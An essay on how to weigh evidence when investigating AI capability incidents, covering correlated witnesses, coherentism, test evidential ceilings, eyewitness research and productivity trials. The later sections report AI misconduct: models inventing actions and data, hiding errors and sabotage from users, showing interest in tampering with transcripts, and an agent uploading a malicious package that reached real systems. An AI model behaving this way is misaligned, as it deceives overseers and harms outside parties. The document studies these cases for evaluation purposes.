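With a correlation of 0.5, five verdicts are worth about 1.7 independent verdicts. A hundred are worth just under two, and adding more would never bring the total to two. This model is simple, and evaluators will rarely know the correlation, but it shows why a second kind of source usually helps more than another dozen of the same kind.

Athletics has a well-known case of a suspect instrument. On 16 July 1988, at the US Olympic trials, Florence Griffith-Joyner ran the 100 metres in 10.49 seconds, 0.27 seconds faster than the world record. A record could stand only with a following wind of no more than 2.0 metres per second, and the track's gauge read 0.0. The Los Angeles Times' *Seoul ’88 : Griffith-Joyner’s Times Sunday Make Record Look Better* (1988) reported that the triple-jump gauge, beside a runway parallel to the track, had read 4.3 moments before her heat and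 2.9 just after it. The track gauge read zero again in the next heat and 5.0 in the one after that. The second zero added little support to the first, since one faulty gauge would explain both. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. TRACK AND FIELD TRIALS : Griffith-Joyner Sets 100 Record* (1988) reported that an official from Omega, which ran the gauges, blamed a crosswind and said he had checked the equipment, though he had never seen two zeros in a row. Pritchard and Pritchard (1994), in *Mathematical models of running*, later estimated the wind at about 4 to 5 metres per second. The record still stood. Olympedia's *100 metres, Women* notes that statisticians continue to think the reading was wrong, but the chairman of the US records committee had said he could not let his opinion of an athlete's ability influence the process. The day after the 10.49, Griffith-Joyner ran 10.61 with a legal wind,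 which also beat the old record and showed that she had the capability regardless of the wind in the earlier race.

### Why each witness has to know something

Philosophers have studied agreement between witnesses because of a dispute about what justifies a belief. Coherentists hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, and they often cite court cases in which several weak witnesses are convincing because they tell the same story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces the argument to C. I. Lewis, who wrote in 1946 that independent agreement makes a story highly probable even if each witness is rather unreliable. Witnesses who were making things up would be unlikely to choose the same false story, because there are so many to choose from.

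Lewis thought that each witness still needed a little credibility. In 1985 Laurence BonJour argued that they needed none, as long as they were independent. Michael Huemer argued against this in 1997, and Erik Olsson published a more general proof in 2002. Olsson assumed that neither report alone changes the probability of the claim. He also assumed that the reports are independent in the sense that, if we already knew whether the claim was true, we could learn nothing about one report from the other. Under these assumptions, the two reports together also leave the probability unchanged.

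A worthless report has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. Multiplying any number of ones gives 1, so collecting more worthless reports adds no evidence. An agent that claims success after every run, whatever happened, supplies reports of this kind.

Lewis was right that weak witnesses can add up to a strong case. Ten independent sources that each had a ratio of 1.5, like the system's summary, would have a combined ratio of about 58. They would raise the team's odds from 1:4 to about 14:1, or a probability of about 94%. In AI testing, it is difficult to find ten independent sources, and ten summaries by copies of the same agent are not independent.

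*Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014) argues that results like Olsson's do not apply when witnesses agree on incidental details. Suppose two operators each name the same minute, out of the forty missing ones, as the time the file left. Two people guessing at random would match about one time in forty, so guesswork is a poor explanation. Copying is still a good explanation, because two people who had read the same chat message would match every time. The shared detail therefore shows that the accounts have a common origin, but the team still has to find out whether that origin was the event or the chat message.

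Philosophers still disagree about what Olsson's proof means for coherentism. Huemer has since rejected his own 1997 argument and prefers different definitions of independence and of having no credibility. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, accepts that witnesses need some individual credibility but denies that this refutes coherentism, since coherentists can accept it too. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, re-examines the results with a model in which beliefs support one another by explaining one another. An evaluator doesn't need to settle this debate. Everyone involved would agree that it matters whether a source would have reported the same thing if the claim had been false, and an evaluator can investigate that.

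### Why a coherent story need not be more probable

In many investigations, each source describes a different part of what happened, and the parts fit together. One record may suggest that the system found a password, another that it opened a connection, and a third that it copied a file. The fit may not be evidence in its own right, though it is tempting to treat it that way.

One reason for caution is that a more detailed account contains more claims, all of which have to be true. The account that the system found a password, opened a connection and copied the file can't be more probable than the claim that it copied the file, though it may well be more convincing.

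Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, found a less obvious problem. They asked whether a more coherent set of reports always deserves more belief, other things being equal. In their model, several independent and equally reliable sources each report a different claim. The probability that all the claims are true depends on two things. One is the source's reliability *r*, which is 1 minus the inverse of its likelihood ratio, so that a ratio of 10 gives an *r* of 0.9 and a ratio of 2 gives 0.5. The other is how probable it was beforehand that none, one, two or more of the claims were false. With *a*₀ for the probability that none is false, *a*₁ for exactly one and so on, the probability for three reports is

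*a*₀ ÷ (*a*₀ + *a*₁(1 − *r*) + *a*₂(1 − *r*)² + *a*₃(1 − *r*)³)

Bovens and Hartmann then compare two sets of three reports that were equally likely to be entirely true before anyone reported anything.

| | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| None false, beforehand | 5% | 5% |
| One false | 30% | 20% |
| Two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| All true, given sources with a ratio of 10 | 61% | 65% |
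| All true, given sources with a ratio of 2 | 17% | 15% |

The second set is stronger evidence when the sources are reliable, but the first is stronger when they are weak. A reliable source seldom reports something false, so the main risk is a single mistake, which was less likely beforehand in the second set. With weak sources, two false reports are still a serious possibility, and those were much more likely beforehand in the second set.

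So whichever set someone calls more coherent, there is a level of source reliability at which it deserves less belief. No ranking of coherence that depends only on these probabilities can avoid this. Bovens and Hartmann show that the problem does not arise for pairs of reports if the pairs were equally likely to be true beforehand, but it does arise for sets of three. They think the most doubtful assumption is that any two sets of reports can be ranked by coherence. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, they still describe coherence as raising confidence when the sources are independent and partly reliable.

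An evaluator therefore can't treat a consistent story as a substitute for assessing the sources. Sources can also be useful without matching. The Stanford encyclopedia compares two pairs of witnesses. In the first pair, both name John as the culprit. In the second, one blames "John or James" and the other "John or Mary". The second pair agree less, yet only John fits both statements. In the invented case, a gateway record might narrow the explanations to the system or a colleague, while a staff rota shows that no colleague was connected. Neither record describes a break-out, but together they might be better evidence of one than two matching notes.

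### How much one test can prove

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, for a fixed testing budget. There is one ceiling for alarming results and another for reassuring ones. If Λ is the probability of a result under elevated risk divided by its probability under acceptable risk, the reassuring ceiling is the largest value of |log₂ Λ| among results for which Λ is at most 1. The ceiling is measured in bits, and each bit halves or doubles the odds.

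On a benchmark of *n* separate prompts, the most reassuring result is no harmful answers at all. Its ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

where *p*ᵤ is the rate of harmful answers from a model with elevated risk and *p*ₛ the rate from an acceptable one. With 520 prompts, a rate of 1 in 1,000 for the risky model and 1 in 2,000 for the acceptable one, the ratio is 0.77, or 0.375 bits. Someone who thought the model equally likely to be either would only drop from 50% to about 44% after a perfect score. The benchmark does better when harm is more common. If both rates were ten times higher, 138 clean prompts would be enough to halve the odds.

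Kaur shows that rescoring or regrouping the results cannot raise the ceiling. For a team with a damaged log, this is the limit from the two-histories argument, expressed as a quantity. Kaur also points out that several tests may share one bottleneck. If a model recognises that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy throughout, the tests together can reveal no more than that strategy lets through, however high their separate ceilings. The same reasoning should apply to a dashboard, an alert and a weekly report that all draw on one log, which together cannot show more than the log recorded.

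A separate ceiling for each direction is useful because many sources can move the odds further one way than the other. In the worked case, the system was 90% likely to claim success if it had got out and 60% likely if it had not, so its claim could multiply the odds by only 1.5. If it had made no claim, the ratio would have been 10% over 40%, which would have cut the odds to a quarter. Silence from a system that usually claims success would be much stronger evidence than the claim, unless the system had a reason to hide a success.

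Kaur calculates the ceiling only for clean benchmark results, using mathematics from 1983 and assuming that the prompts are roughly independent. Adding up the ceilings of different kinds of evidence is still an unsolved problem, and Kaur is not confident that the idea would work for real safety arguments, which mix numbers with qualitative reasoning. Nobody can yet calculate a ceiling for an investigation like METR's.

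### Grading the source apart from the report

Intelligence analysts have long dealt with mixed sources without calculating ratios. Many services in NATO countries give each report a letter for the source's reliability and a number for the information's credibility. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), and the numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable). An F or a 6 means that the analyst cannot judge. A report graded B3 comes from a usually reliable source and is possibly true.

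The two grades are separate because good sources are sometimes wrong and bad ones are sometimes right. *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents* (2019) similarly assesses a report by what other evidence confirms or contradicts it, and its source by matters such as character and past record. The analyst then combines the two assessments into a probability that the report is true. In an AI test, separate grades would stop a team from believing an improbable note simply because a trusted operator wrote it, or from ignoring a checkable claim because an unreliable agent made it.

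Two-part grades have several weaknesses. The letters have no agreed probabilities, so one analyst's "usually reliable" may mean 70% and another's 90%. An analyst who trusts a source is also likely to find its report credible, so the second grade may add little to the first. It is unclear whether an improbable report from an excellent source deserves more belief than a plausible one from a poor source. Finally, a single letter suits a source that is equally reliable about everything, and few sources are. For example, an operator may accurately report what was on a screen but misjudge how an agent got through a gateway.

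Corroboration causes the most trouble. If an analyst raises a report's number to 1 because a second source confirms it, and then adds that source to the case as further evidence, the analyst has counted it twice. The grades also do not show whether the two sources had spoken to each other, so two B2 reports look like solid support even if both came from one briefing. Evaluators who adopt the system should add a third entry to each report, listing what the source had read or heard before making the report. In the invented case, that entry for the operator's note would have mentioned the chat channel.

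## When is a person's account reliable enough to count?

In the invented case, the operator wrote that the system had got out. The operator may have watched a connection open on the gateway's screen, or may have come back from a break, found the file on the outside server and inferred the escape. The note would read the same either way. But if the operator only inferred the escape, the note adds almost no evidence beyond the file itself, because anyone who found the file could have drawn the same conclusion.

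People tend to be better at reporting an event they saw than at judging what caused it or how large an effect was. "A connection opened at ten past three" reports an event. "The model found a flaw in the gateway" is a judgement of cause, and "the model made me twice as fast" is a judgement of size. Size is especially hard to judge because it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the model, which nobody saw.

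The people who might testify about an AI system's capabilities have seen different things:

| Witness | What they can report at first hand | What they can only judge |
|---|---|---|
| An operator who watched a run | What appeared on the screen and what staff did to the machines | How the agent did it |
| An expert red-teamer, a specialist who tries to get dangerous help from a model | What they asked and what the model answered | Whether the answers would help someone who knows less |
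| A participant in a trial of AI help | What they tried and where they got stuck | How they would have done without the AI |
| Staff asked what a model can do | The tasks they gave it and what came back | Whether it could replace a colleague |

The operator and others on shift are often the best witnesses to whether a person helped the agent, which its log may not show. If a colleague says they opened a connection during the night, the team can usually believe it, since few people make up an embarrassing mistake. A denial is weaker evidence, because a colleague who had forgotten opening the connection would also deny it.

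Expert red-teamers matter most in biology and chemistry, where testers can't let anyone make the real weapon. Anthropic includes their findings in the biological-risk section of Claude Mythos Preview's system card, the safety report it published with the model. An expert can tell which of a model's answers were correct but may misjudge what a novice would do with them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) compared a trial's results with forecasts by subject experts and superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction. The forecasters expected 12% of novices to complete a core set of laboratory tasks with the internet alone and 27% with AI as well, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

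Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and ask a precise follow-up question, while novices often can't. An expert who gets dangerous help from a model may therefore have supplied part of the skill. The record should include the expert's questions so that others can see how much knowledge they required.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known test of people's judgement about AI help, a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 software developers. They worked on 246 tasks in mature projects that they had contributed to for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the developer could use AI.

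Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. At those rates, a job that takes 100 minutes without AI would take 119 minutes with it, and the developers would believe it had taken 80.

METR's 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. The true slowdown may have been small, but even a 2% slowdown contradicts the belief in a 20% gain. Experience did little to correct this error. By the end, each developer had done about fifteen tasks, some with AI and some without, but their average estimate had moved by only four percentage points.

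The trial's developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the trial is not evidence about current models. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, including agents that carry out whole tasks. Ten of the original developers took part, along with 47 new ones. The original developers were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), and the new ones were an estimated 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

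METR considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted to holding back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some found it hard to say how long a task had taken because they worked on something else while an agent was running. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

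The tools have improved, but it is unclear whether people have become better at judging their effect. When METR (2026) reviewed the evidence in May 2026, the 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had compared self-estimates with measurements for the same people and the same quantity.

Self-estimates may still contain some information. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second experiment and estimated a 12% speedup on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. If that result holds despite the problems with the data, the developers had some idea of where AI would help, though not of how much. An evaluator might likewise take seriously a volunteer's view that the AI helped more with one step than another, but ignore the volunteer's claim that it made the work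 five times easier.

People's answers also depend a great deal on what they are asked. METR surveyed 349 technical workers and asked about speed and value separately. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had increased by only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Both answers could be true, since AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an interactive chart when a simple table would be enough.

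METR then looked closely at the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It found public work by only two of them, and is confident that both overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards thinking its staff had learned from the 2025 result, but accepts that they may have overcorrected.

Only 3% of respondents gave answers so inconsistent that METR removed them, which shows that most people answered carefully but not that they were right. Someone who overestimates what AI does for them will probably overestimate it in every question, so their answers would still be consistent.

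A claim about dangerous help can have the same weakness. A person who says "I could never have done this without the model" may be sincere, but is still estimating what they could have done alone. If they instead describe events, such as "The model told me that my sample was contaminated, and the next attempt worked", an evaluator can look for those events in the chat history and the laboratory notebook.

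### Asking a company's own staff

AI companies ask their staff what a model can do because they are running out of other tests that can measure it. Anthropic needed to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, could automate research, but the model had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on an internal survey of 16 employees.

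In the survey, 16 people gave their opinions on whether the model could take over the job of an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Relying heavily on these opinions, Anthropic concluded that the model could not easily do so, and therefore that the risk of it automating any kind of research and development was very low.

According to METR, the staff survey for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, also covered fewer than 20 people. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a poll of 130 people on the company's Slack. A larger sample helps if people's errors are independent, but colleagues use the same model, hear the same internal talk and work for the same employer. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, 16 answers would be worth about 1.9 independent ones by the formula for related evidence, and 130 answers about 2.0.

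Employees may exaggerate how much a model helps them because they are proud of it. They may also understate what it can do if they know that a finding of dangerous capability would bring restrictions or delay a release. The same person can do both, so an evaluator can't correct for bias by treating every answer as an exaggeration.

Respondents to the surveys are also forecasting when they say what a model could do after three months of improvements, since nobody has observed that. If a company follows up with people whose answers surprised it, it should also follow up with some whose answers it expected, because otherwise revised answers can shift the result in only one direction.

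The quantity is also hard to define. Anthropic reports in its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, AI has not produced a lasting doubling in how fast the company develops its models. It also says that the model is far from being a substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and that outside testing gave consistent findings. The executive summary does not cite a staff survey for this.

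Self-reports would be a poor way to apply a 2× threshold. The same METR respondents, describing the same work, would appear well above the threshold on the speed question and at or below it on the value questions. Neither kind of question measures a company's overall pace of development, since coding twice as fast may only lengthen the queue for computers or review.

In one Anthropic survey, employees credited Claude with a 50% boost in productivity. The company polled 1,334 employees in August 2026, and NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 59% said a task took them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of Americans who use AI at work. Anthropic's staff may get more out of the tools because they are skilled users with access to the newest models, or they may be more inclined to believe that they do. The poll can't show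 which explanation is right, however many people it includes.

METR still thinks surveys are worth running, because they are cheap and can address questions that experiments can't. It advises companies to define carefully what they are measuring, ask about value instead of speed, and survey managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work. Managers might judge value better, though they are further from the events.

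For a capability decision, asking staff for cases would be more useful than asking for opinions. A researcher who thinks the model could replace a junior colleague can name the longest project it has finished without help and hand over the files, and one who disagrees can name a task it failed. Anthropic did something like this for Claude Mythos Preview by publishing examples of the model's shortcomings compared with the company's researchers, alongside the survey results. The company chose the examples, so they can't show how often the model falls short, but a reader can at least dispute them.

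### A trial that measured the result itself

Hong and colleagues tested whether AI helped by running a randomized experiment rather than relying on anyone's impression. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks using harmless materials. Together, the tasks resemble the procedure for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The AI companies' safety filters were off.

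Task completion was judged using instrument data. For the cell-culture task, an automated counter measured how many cells a participant had grown and what share were alive, and the participant had to pass set limits three times in a row. A sequencing company read the DNA that participants had assembled. In another task, participants reported their own figures but also had to submit the instrument's raw data file, and staff checked the figures against it.

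The people assessing the samples did not know who had used AI. Participants labelled their samples with a secret code, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment mixed the samples from both groups before passing them on. This protects against even honest assessors giving a borderline sample the benefit of the doubt when they expect it to be good.

Throughout the trial, software recorded chats with the AI models, web searches and time spent in each program. Staff logged attendance and results. The coverage was good but incomplete. For example, Claude's chat data had no file export function, so the count of images participants uploaded covers only the OpenAI and Google models.

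The researchers still needed testimony about what happened outside the logs. They asked participants in the internet-only group whether they had used AI anyway. Four admitted it, 65 denied it and seven gave no answer. Participants know what they did, but they had a reason to hide breaking the rules, so the four admissions are more convincing than the 65 denials. Excluding the four participants who admitted using AI did not change any conclusion.

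Twenty-five participants left early or missed more than four of the 39 sessions. Hong and colleagues treated them as non-completers in the main analysis, although, judging by the figures, tasks they had already finished still counted. Treating dropouts this way is more reasonable than scoring a run with a lost log as a failure, because a person who quits has not completed the remaining tasks.

The choice did affect one result. In the full group, 68.8% of people with AI completed the cell-culture task, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a difference that meets the standard. Hong and colleagues reported both results, so readers can see how much depends on the people who left.

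AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome, completing all three core tasks. Four people succeeded with it and five without. So few finished that, by the researchers' calculation, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier systems could do.

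Participants' impressions only partly matched these results. Between the second week and the last, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. The AI users' disappointment fits the lack of effect on the core tasks. But they got further than the other group at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and completed cell culture about six days sooner. They could not have known that, because each had done the work only with AI.

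The developers in METR's study thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. In the laboratory study, the people using AI became less confident in it, although their group was probably getting some benefit. Self-estimates can err in either direction, so an evaluator can't correct them by subtracting a fixed amount for optimism.

### What eyewitness research adds

People's memories are easy to disturb, even memories of events they saw directly. Psychologists have mostly studied witnesses to crimes and accidents, so applying their findings to someone watching a computer screen is an inference, but fading memory and outside influence should cause much the same problems.

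The wording of a question can change the answer. An investigator who asks an operator "When did the agent break out?", for example, suggests that it did. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going. Students who were asked about cars that "smashed" into each other gave an average of about 41 miles an hour, while those asked about cars that "contacted" each other gave about 32. In a second experiment, the researchers asked students a week later whether they had seen broken glass, though the film had shown none. Some 32% of those who had heard "smashed" said they had, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit".

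Witnesses also absorb one another's memories. In an experiment that Fiona Gabbert and colleagues published in 2003, pairs of people believed they had watched the same film, but each version contained details missing from the other. After the pairs discussed the film, 71% of the participants reported at least one detail they could only have heard from their partner. They weren't lying, and an interviewer would have had no easy way to tell which details came from the partner.

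A witness's confidence is much more informative at the first report than later. In a 2017 review, John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded that witnesses who are highly confident at a properly run first identification are usually right, while unsure ones are wrong far more often. But confidence grows for reasons unrelated to memory. In 1998, Wells and Amy Bradfield showed that people who picked the wrong man from a set of photographs, and then heard "Good, you identified the suspect", remembered being more certain and having a better view. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett studied the trials of people later cleared by DNA. In more than half of the trials with a mistaken eyewitness, the witness had been unsure at first.

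Delay makes both problems worse. In 2010 James Sauer and colleagues reported a study of more than a thousand people who tried to identify a stranger they had seen, either immediately or several weeks later. After the delay, identifications were weaker evidence and witnesses were more overconfident, though a confident witness was still more likely to be right than a hesitant one. A long gap also leaves time for briefings, press reports and conversations, so staff at a company whose AI agents have been in the news for a month will have heard many leading questions.

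### Six conditions for a useful account

These findings suggest what an evaluator should look for in a person's account of a run:

1. The witness saw the event. Anything they inferred or heard from someone else appears separately.
2. They wrote it down at the time, with how sure they were, before hearing what others thought had happened.
3. Someone questioned them apart from the other witnesses, starting with "What did you see?"
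4. The account contains specific details that another record could contradict, such as a time, a machine's name or the exact text of an error message.
5. They stated their interests, including any mistake of their own that a different explanation would expose.
6. They recorded what they did not see.

Evaluators are most likely to forget the last of these. Suppose the operator in the invented case was at the desk for 25 of the missing 40 minutes and could see the agent's screen but not the gateway's. Their statement "I saw nobody help the system" is true but almost worthless as evidence, because someone could have opened a connection during the other 15 minutes, or at any time from another machine. If the operator mentions the absence in the note, the team knows to look for a record of those 15 minutes.

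Each of the six conditions makes a false account less likely or easier to catch, so the team can reasonably give a higher likelihood ratio to an account that meets more of them. An account can still be useful without meeting all six. For example, an undated recollection from a month later can help the team decide which server records to request. If the witness didn't see the event, the team should use the account only to decide where to look, and should not count it as evidence in addition to whatever the witness had read.

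An account that meets all six conditions is good evidence only of what the witness saw. If the operator noted at 03:10 that a window on the agent's screen showed files from the outside server, and the server's own record has a connection at 03:09, the team can be confident that the test machine reached the outside. The operator still can't say whether the agent exploited an unknown flaw or used a leftover password, unless the commands were on the screen and the operator understood them.

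A dispute in mountaineering shows how hard it is to repair weak testimony later. In October 2013 the Swiss climber Ueli Steck reported that he had climbed the south face of Annapurna, in Nepal, and descended, alone and in 28 hours. He had lost his camera, had no GPS data and had passed the summit at night. *Trust But Verify* (MacDonald, 2014) explains that the *American Alpine Journal* took Steck's word because his fitness and past climbs made the ascent plausible, and Cahall's *Ueli Steck* notes that the jury of the Piolets d'Or, a leading climbing award, honoured it in March 2014. That month a newspaper reported that two Sherpas on the expedition had seen Steck's headlamp high on the face. Popier's *Annapurna 1, South face, Ueli Steck, 8-9 October 2013* later compared the witnesses' accounts. One of the Sherpas had said that a teammate was watching with him at midnight, but the teammate,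 who described looking out at about that time, didn't mention a light. Others who got up that night didn't report a light either, and the cameraman said nobody talked about one in the morning. None of them had noted exact times. Popier also counted four different versions of what happened at the summit, though he did not put his questions to Steck. Yannick Graziani, who repeated the route two weeks after Steck, at first defended him but came to doubt him, according to Suburban Mountaineer's *Ueli Steck and the Graziani-Benoist Odyssey on Annapurna* (2020). Steck's record was good evidence that he could make such a climb, but much weaker evidence that he had made this one. The entry in the Himalayan Database's *Annapurna I* lists the summit as reached and the ascent as disputed.

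## When can an AI system's account be used?

The team in the invented case has a closing summary in which the AI system claims to have got out, and the chain of thought from the five logged hours. It could also give the whole log to another AI system and ask for an explanation. Each of these three kinds of text can be wrong for a different reason, though people may loosely call them all "what the AI said". An agent that summarises its own run may benefit from making the run look better than it was. A chain of thought may leave out what caused the agent to act. An AI system that reads the log afterwards took no part in the run, so its account depends on how well it interprets the log.

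### What agents report about their own work

In April 2025 the research group Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have done things it could not do, such as running code when it had no tool for that. When questioned, it tended to defend the claim with more invented detail.

Newer models have given false accounts too. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour from roughly the previous six months. *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (Martin, 2026) describes one from the development of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model wrote hidden notes reminding itself to hide errors from users. Some notes called for inventing missing data. In another case, a system couldn't find the figures it needed to answer a routine question, so it made them up.

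Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* adds that, according to OpenAI, models often followed the instructions to hide mistakes. OpenAI also warned that six cases do not show how common such behaviour is, so an evaluator can't derive a likelihood ratio from them. But they do show that a false statement in a summary may not be accidental. An agent working from notes with such instructions could give the same false account several times, so consistency would not show that the account is true.

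One of the six cases should worry anyone who checks an agent's account against outside sources. An unreleased model had solved a problem correctly with code, but the request called for a web source, so the model uploaded its own file to the internet without permission in order to cite it. The upload worked, but the attempt to cite the file failed. If the citation had worked, a reader who followed the link would have found a page that agreed with the answer because the same model had written both.

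Forkast reports that in UK AISI tests, GPT-5.6 Sol often played down or left out its cheating when it summarised its work for users. In 76% of the test runs in which it continued sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it. If a model concealed 76% of its misconduct and never confessed to misconduct it had not committed, a summary that mentioned no misconduct would have a likelihood ratio of 0.76 and would lower a 50% suspicion only to about 43%.

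A claim of success from GPT-5.6 Sol needs similar caution. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness, and found that the model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the cheating.

### What the chain of thought adds

UK AISI also found that GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought described its strategies as cheating, but the model's summaries left them out. AI monitors that read the chain of thought were significantly more reliable than monitors that were given only the actions. So an evaluator who has the chain of thought should usually prefer it to the closing summary.

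The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also candid. At least 20% of the agents in METR's collection showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but they did not seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though anyone with the full transcript could read it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR isn't sure why the agents assumed this. The assumption helped the investigators because the agents, like people, wrote more frankly when they expected no readers. An agent that expected readers might write differently.

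The written reasoning of newer models may already be less complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Apollo Research, a safety group with early access to GPT-5.6 Sol, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The reasoning alone can't show whether the newer model is worse at recognising tests or recognises them without writing it down.

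In a 2025 experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' chains of thought mention something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from a hacking exercise.

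Anthropic has since studied a much closer case, an incident it found when reviewing its own cybersecurity tests in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5 was attempting a hacking exercise and had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up gave it access. It uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Throughout, its chain of thought mostly described the internet as a simulation. In its first account, on 30 July, Anthropic took these descriptions more or less at face value and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. Anthropic now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

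Two experiments changed Anthropic's mind. In one, researchers showed the results of the agent's tool calls, one at a time, to separate instances of the same model, which judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. In its chain of thought during the incident, the agent had clearly judged only 1% that way. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the rest. The model could recognise the evidence, but apparently not after working for hours on the assumption that nothing was real.

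In the other experiment, researchers edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to uploading the package, adding signs that the internet was real, and had the model continue from there many times. The share of runs in which its reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still took out-of-bounds actions in about 45% of runs, with or without the added signs. If a mistaken belief had caused the attack, correcting it should have reduced the attacks. The model gave up its original upload route only when they added a line stating outright that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

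Edited transcripts don't reproduce the incident exactly. In the longer continuations, another AI model had to invent the results of tool calls, and AI graders judged what the agent did. The agent may also have kept misbehaving partly because the earlier transcript was full of misbehaviour.

But the written reasoning can matter a lot. In another incident, an internal research model broke into outside companies' systems and stopped after recognising a real company's name. When Anthropic replayed that moment without changes, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. It backed off in every run when researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real, and in no runs when they began it with a statement that the target was simulated. A sentence placed in the model's reasoning may be harder to ignore than evidence in a tool result, so the two models may not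 differ as much as these figures suggest.

When crediting a capability, the system's method usually matters more than its motive, and a chain of thought is better evidence of method than of motive. If the system in the invented case wrote that it would try the password from the settings file, and the next log entry is a login, the login confirms the plan. A statement about what the system believed or wanted has no matching entry to check it against.

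### Why asking the model later tells you little

A language model does not normally store memories of its runs. While an agent works, it can draw on its context, the text that the model reads before producing each step. A new instance of the same model, started after the run ends, has the same skills but none of that text. Its account of what the earlier instance did is therefore a guess unless it is given the log, and then it can only reread what the log records.

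If the team loads the five surviving hours of logs into the system's context and asks about the missing forty minutes, the system may give a fluent answer with commands and times. That answer would come entirely from the logs the team already has and the model's general knowledge of how break-outs happen, so it would add no record of what happened in the gap. It would probably look similar whether or not the system had got out.

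Even the instance that did the work may no longer have a full record of it. When a long run fills the available context, the harness replaces the earlier text with a summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Almost none of the answers before the second compaction acknowledged that they might, but about 40% did just afterwards, even though only the text the model was reading had changed.

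Anthropic's method is about as close as anyone can get to questioning an agent during a run. Researchers cut the transcript at a chosen action, insert a question and have the model answer. Soon after the agent committed to uploading the package, the model acknowledged a possible real-world impact in about 88% of its answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the agent published the package, around action 1,400. An investigator who asked only at that point would have concluded that the agent had never suspected a real-world impact.

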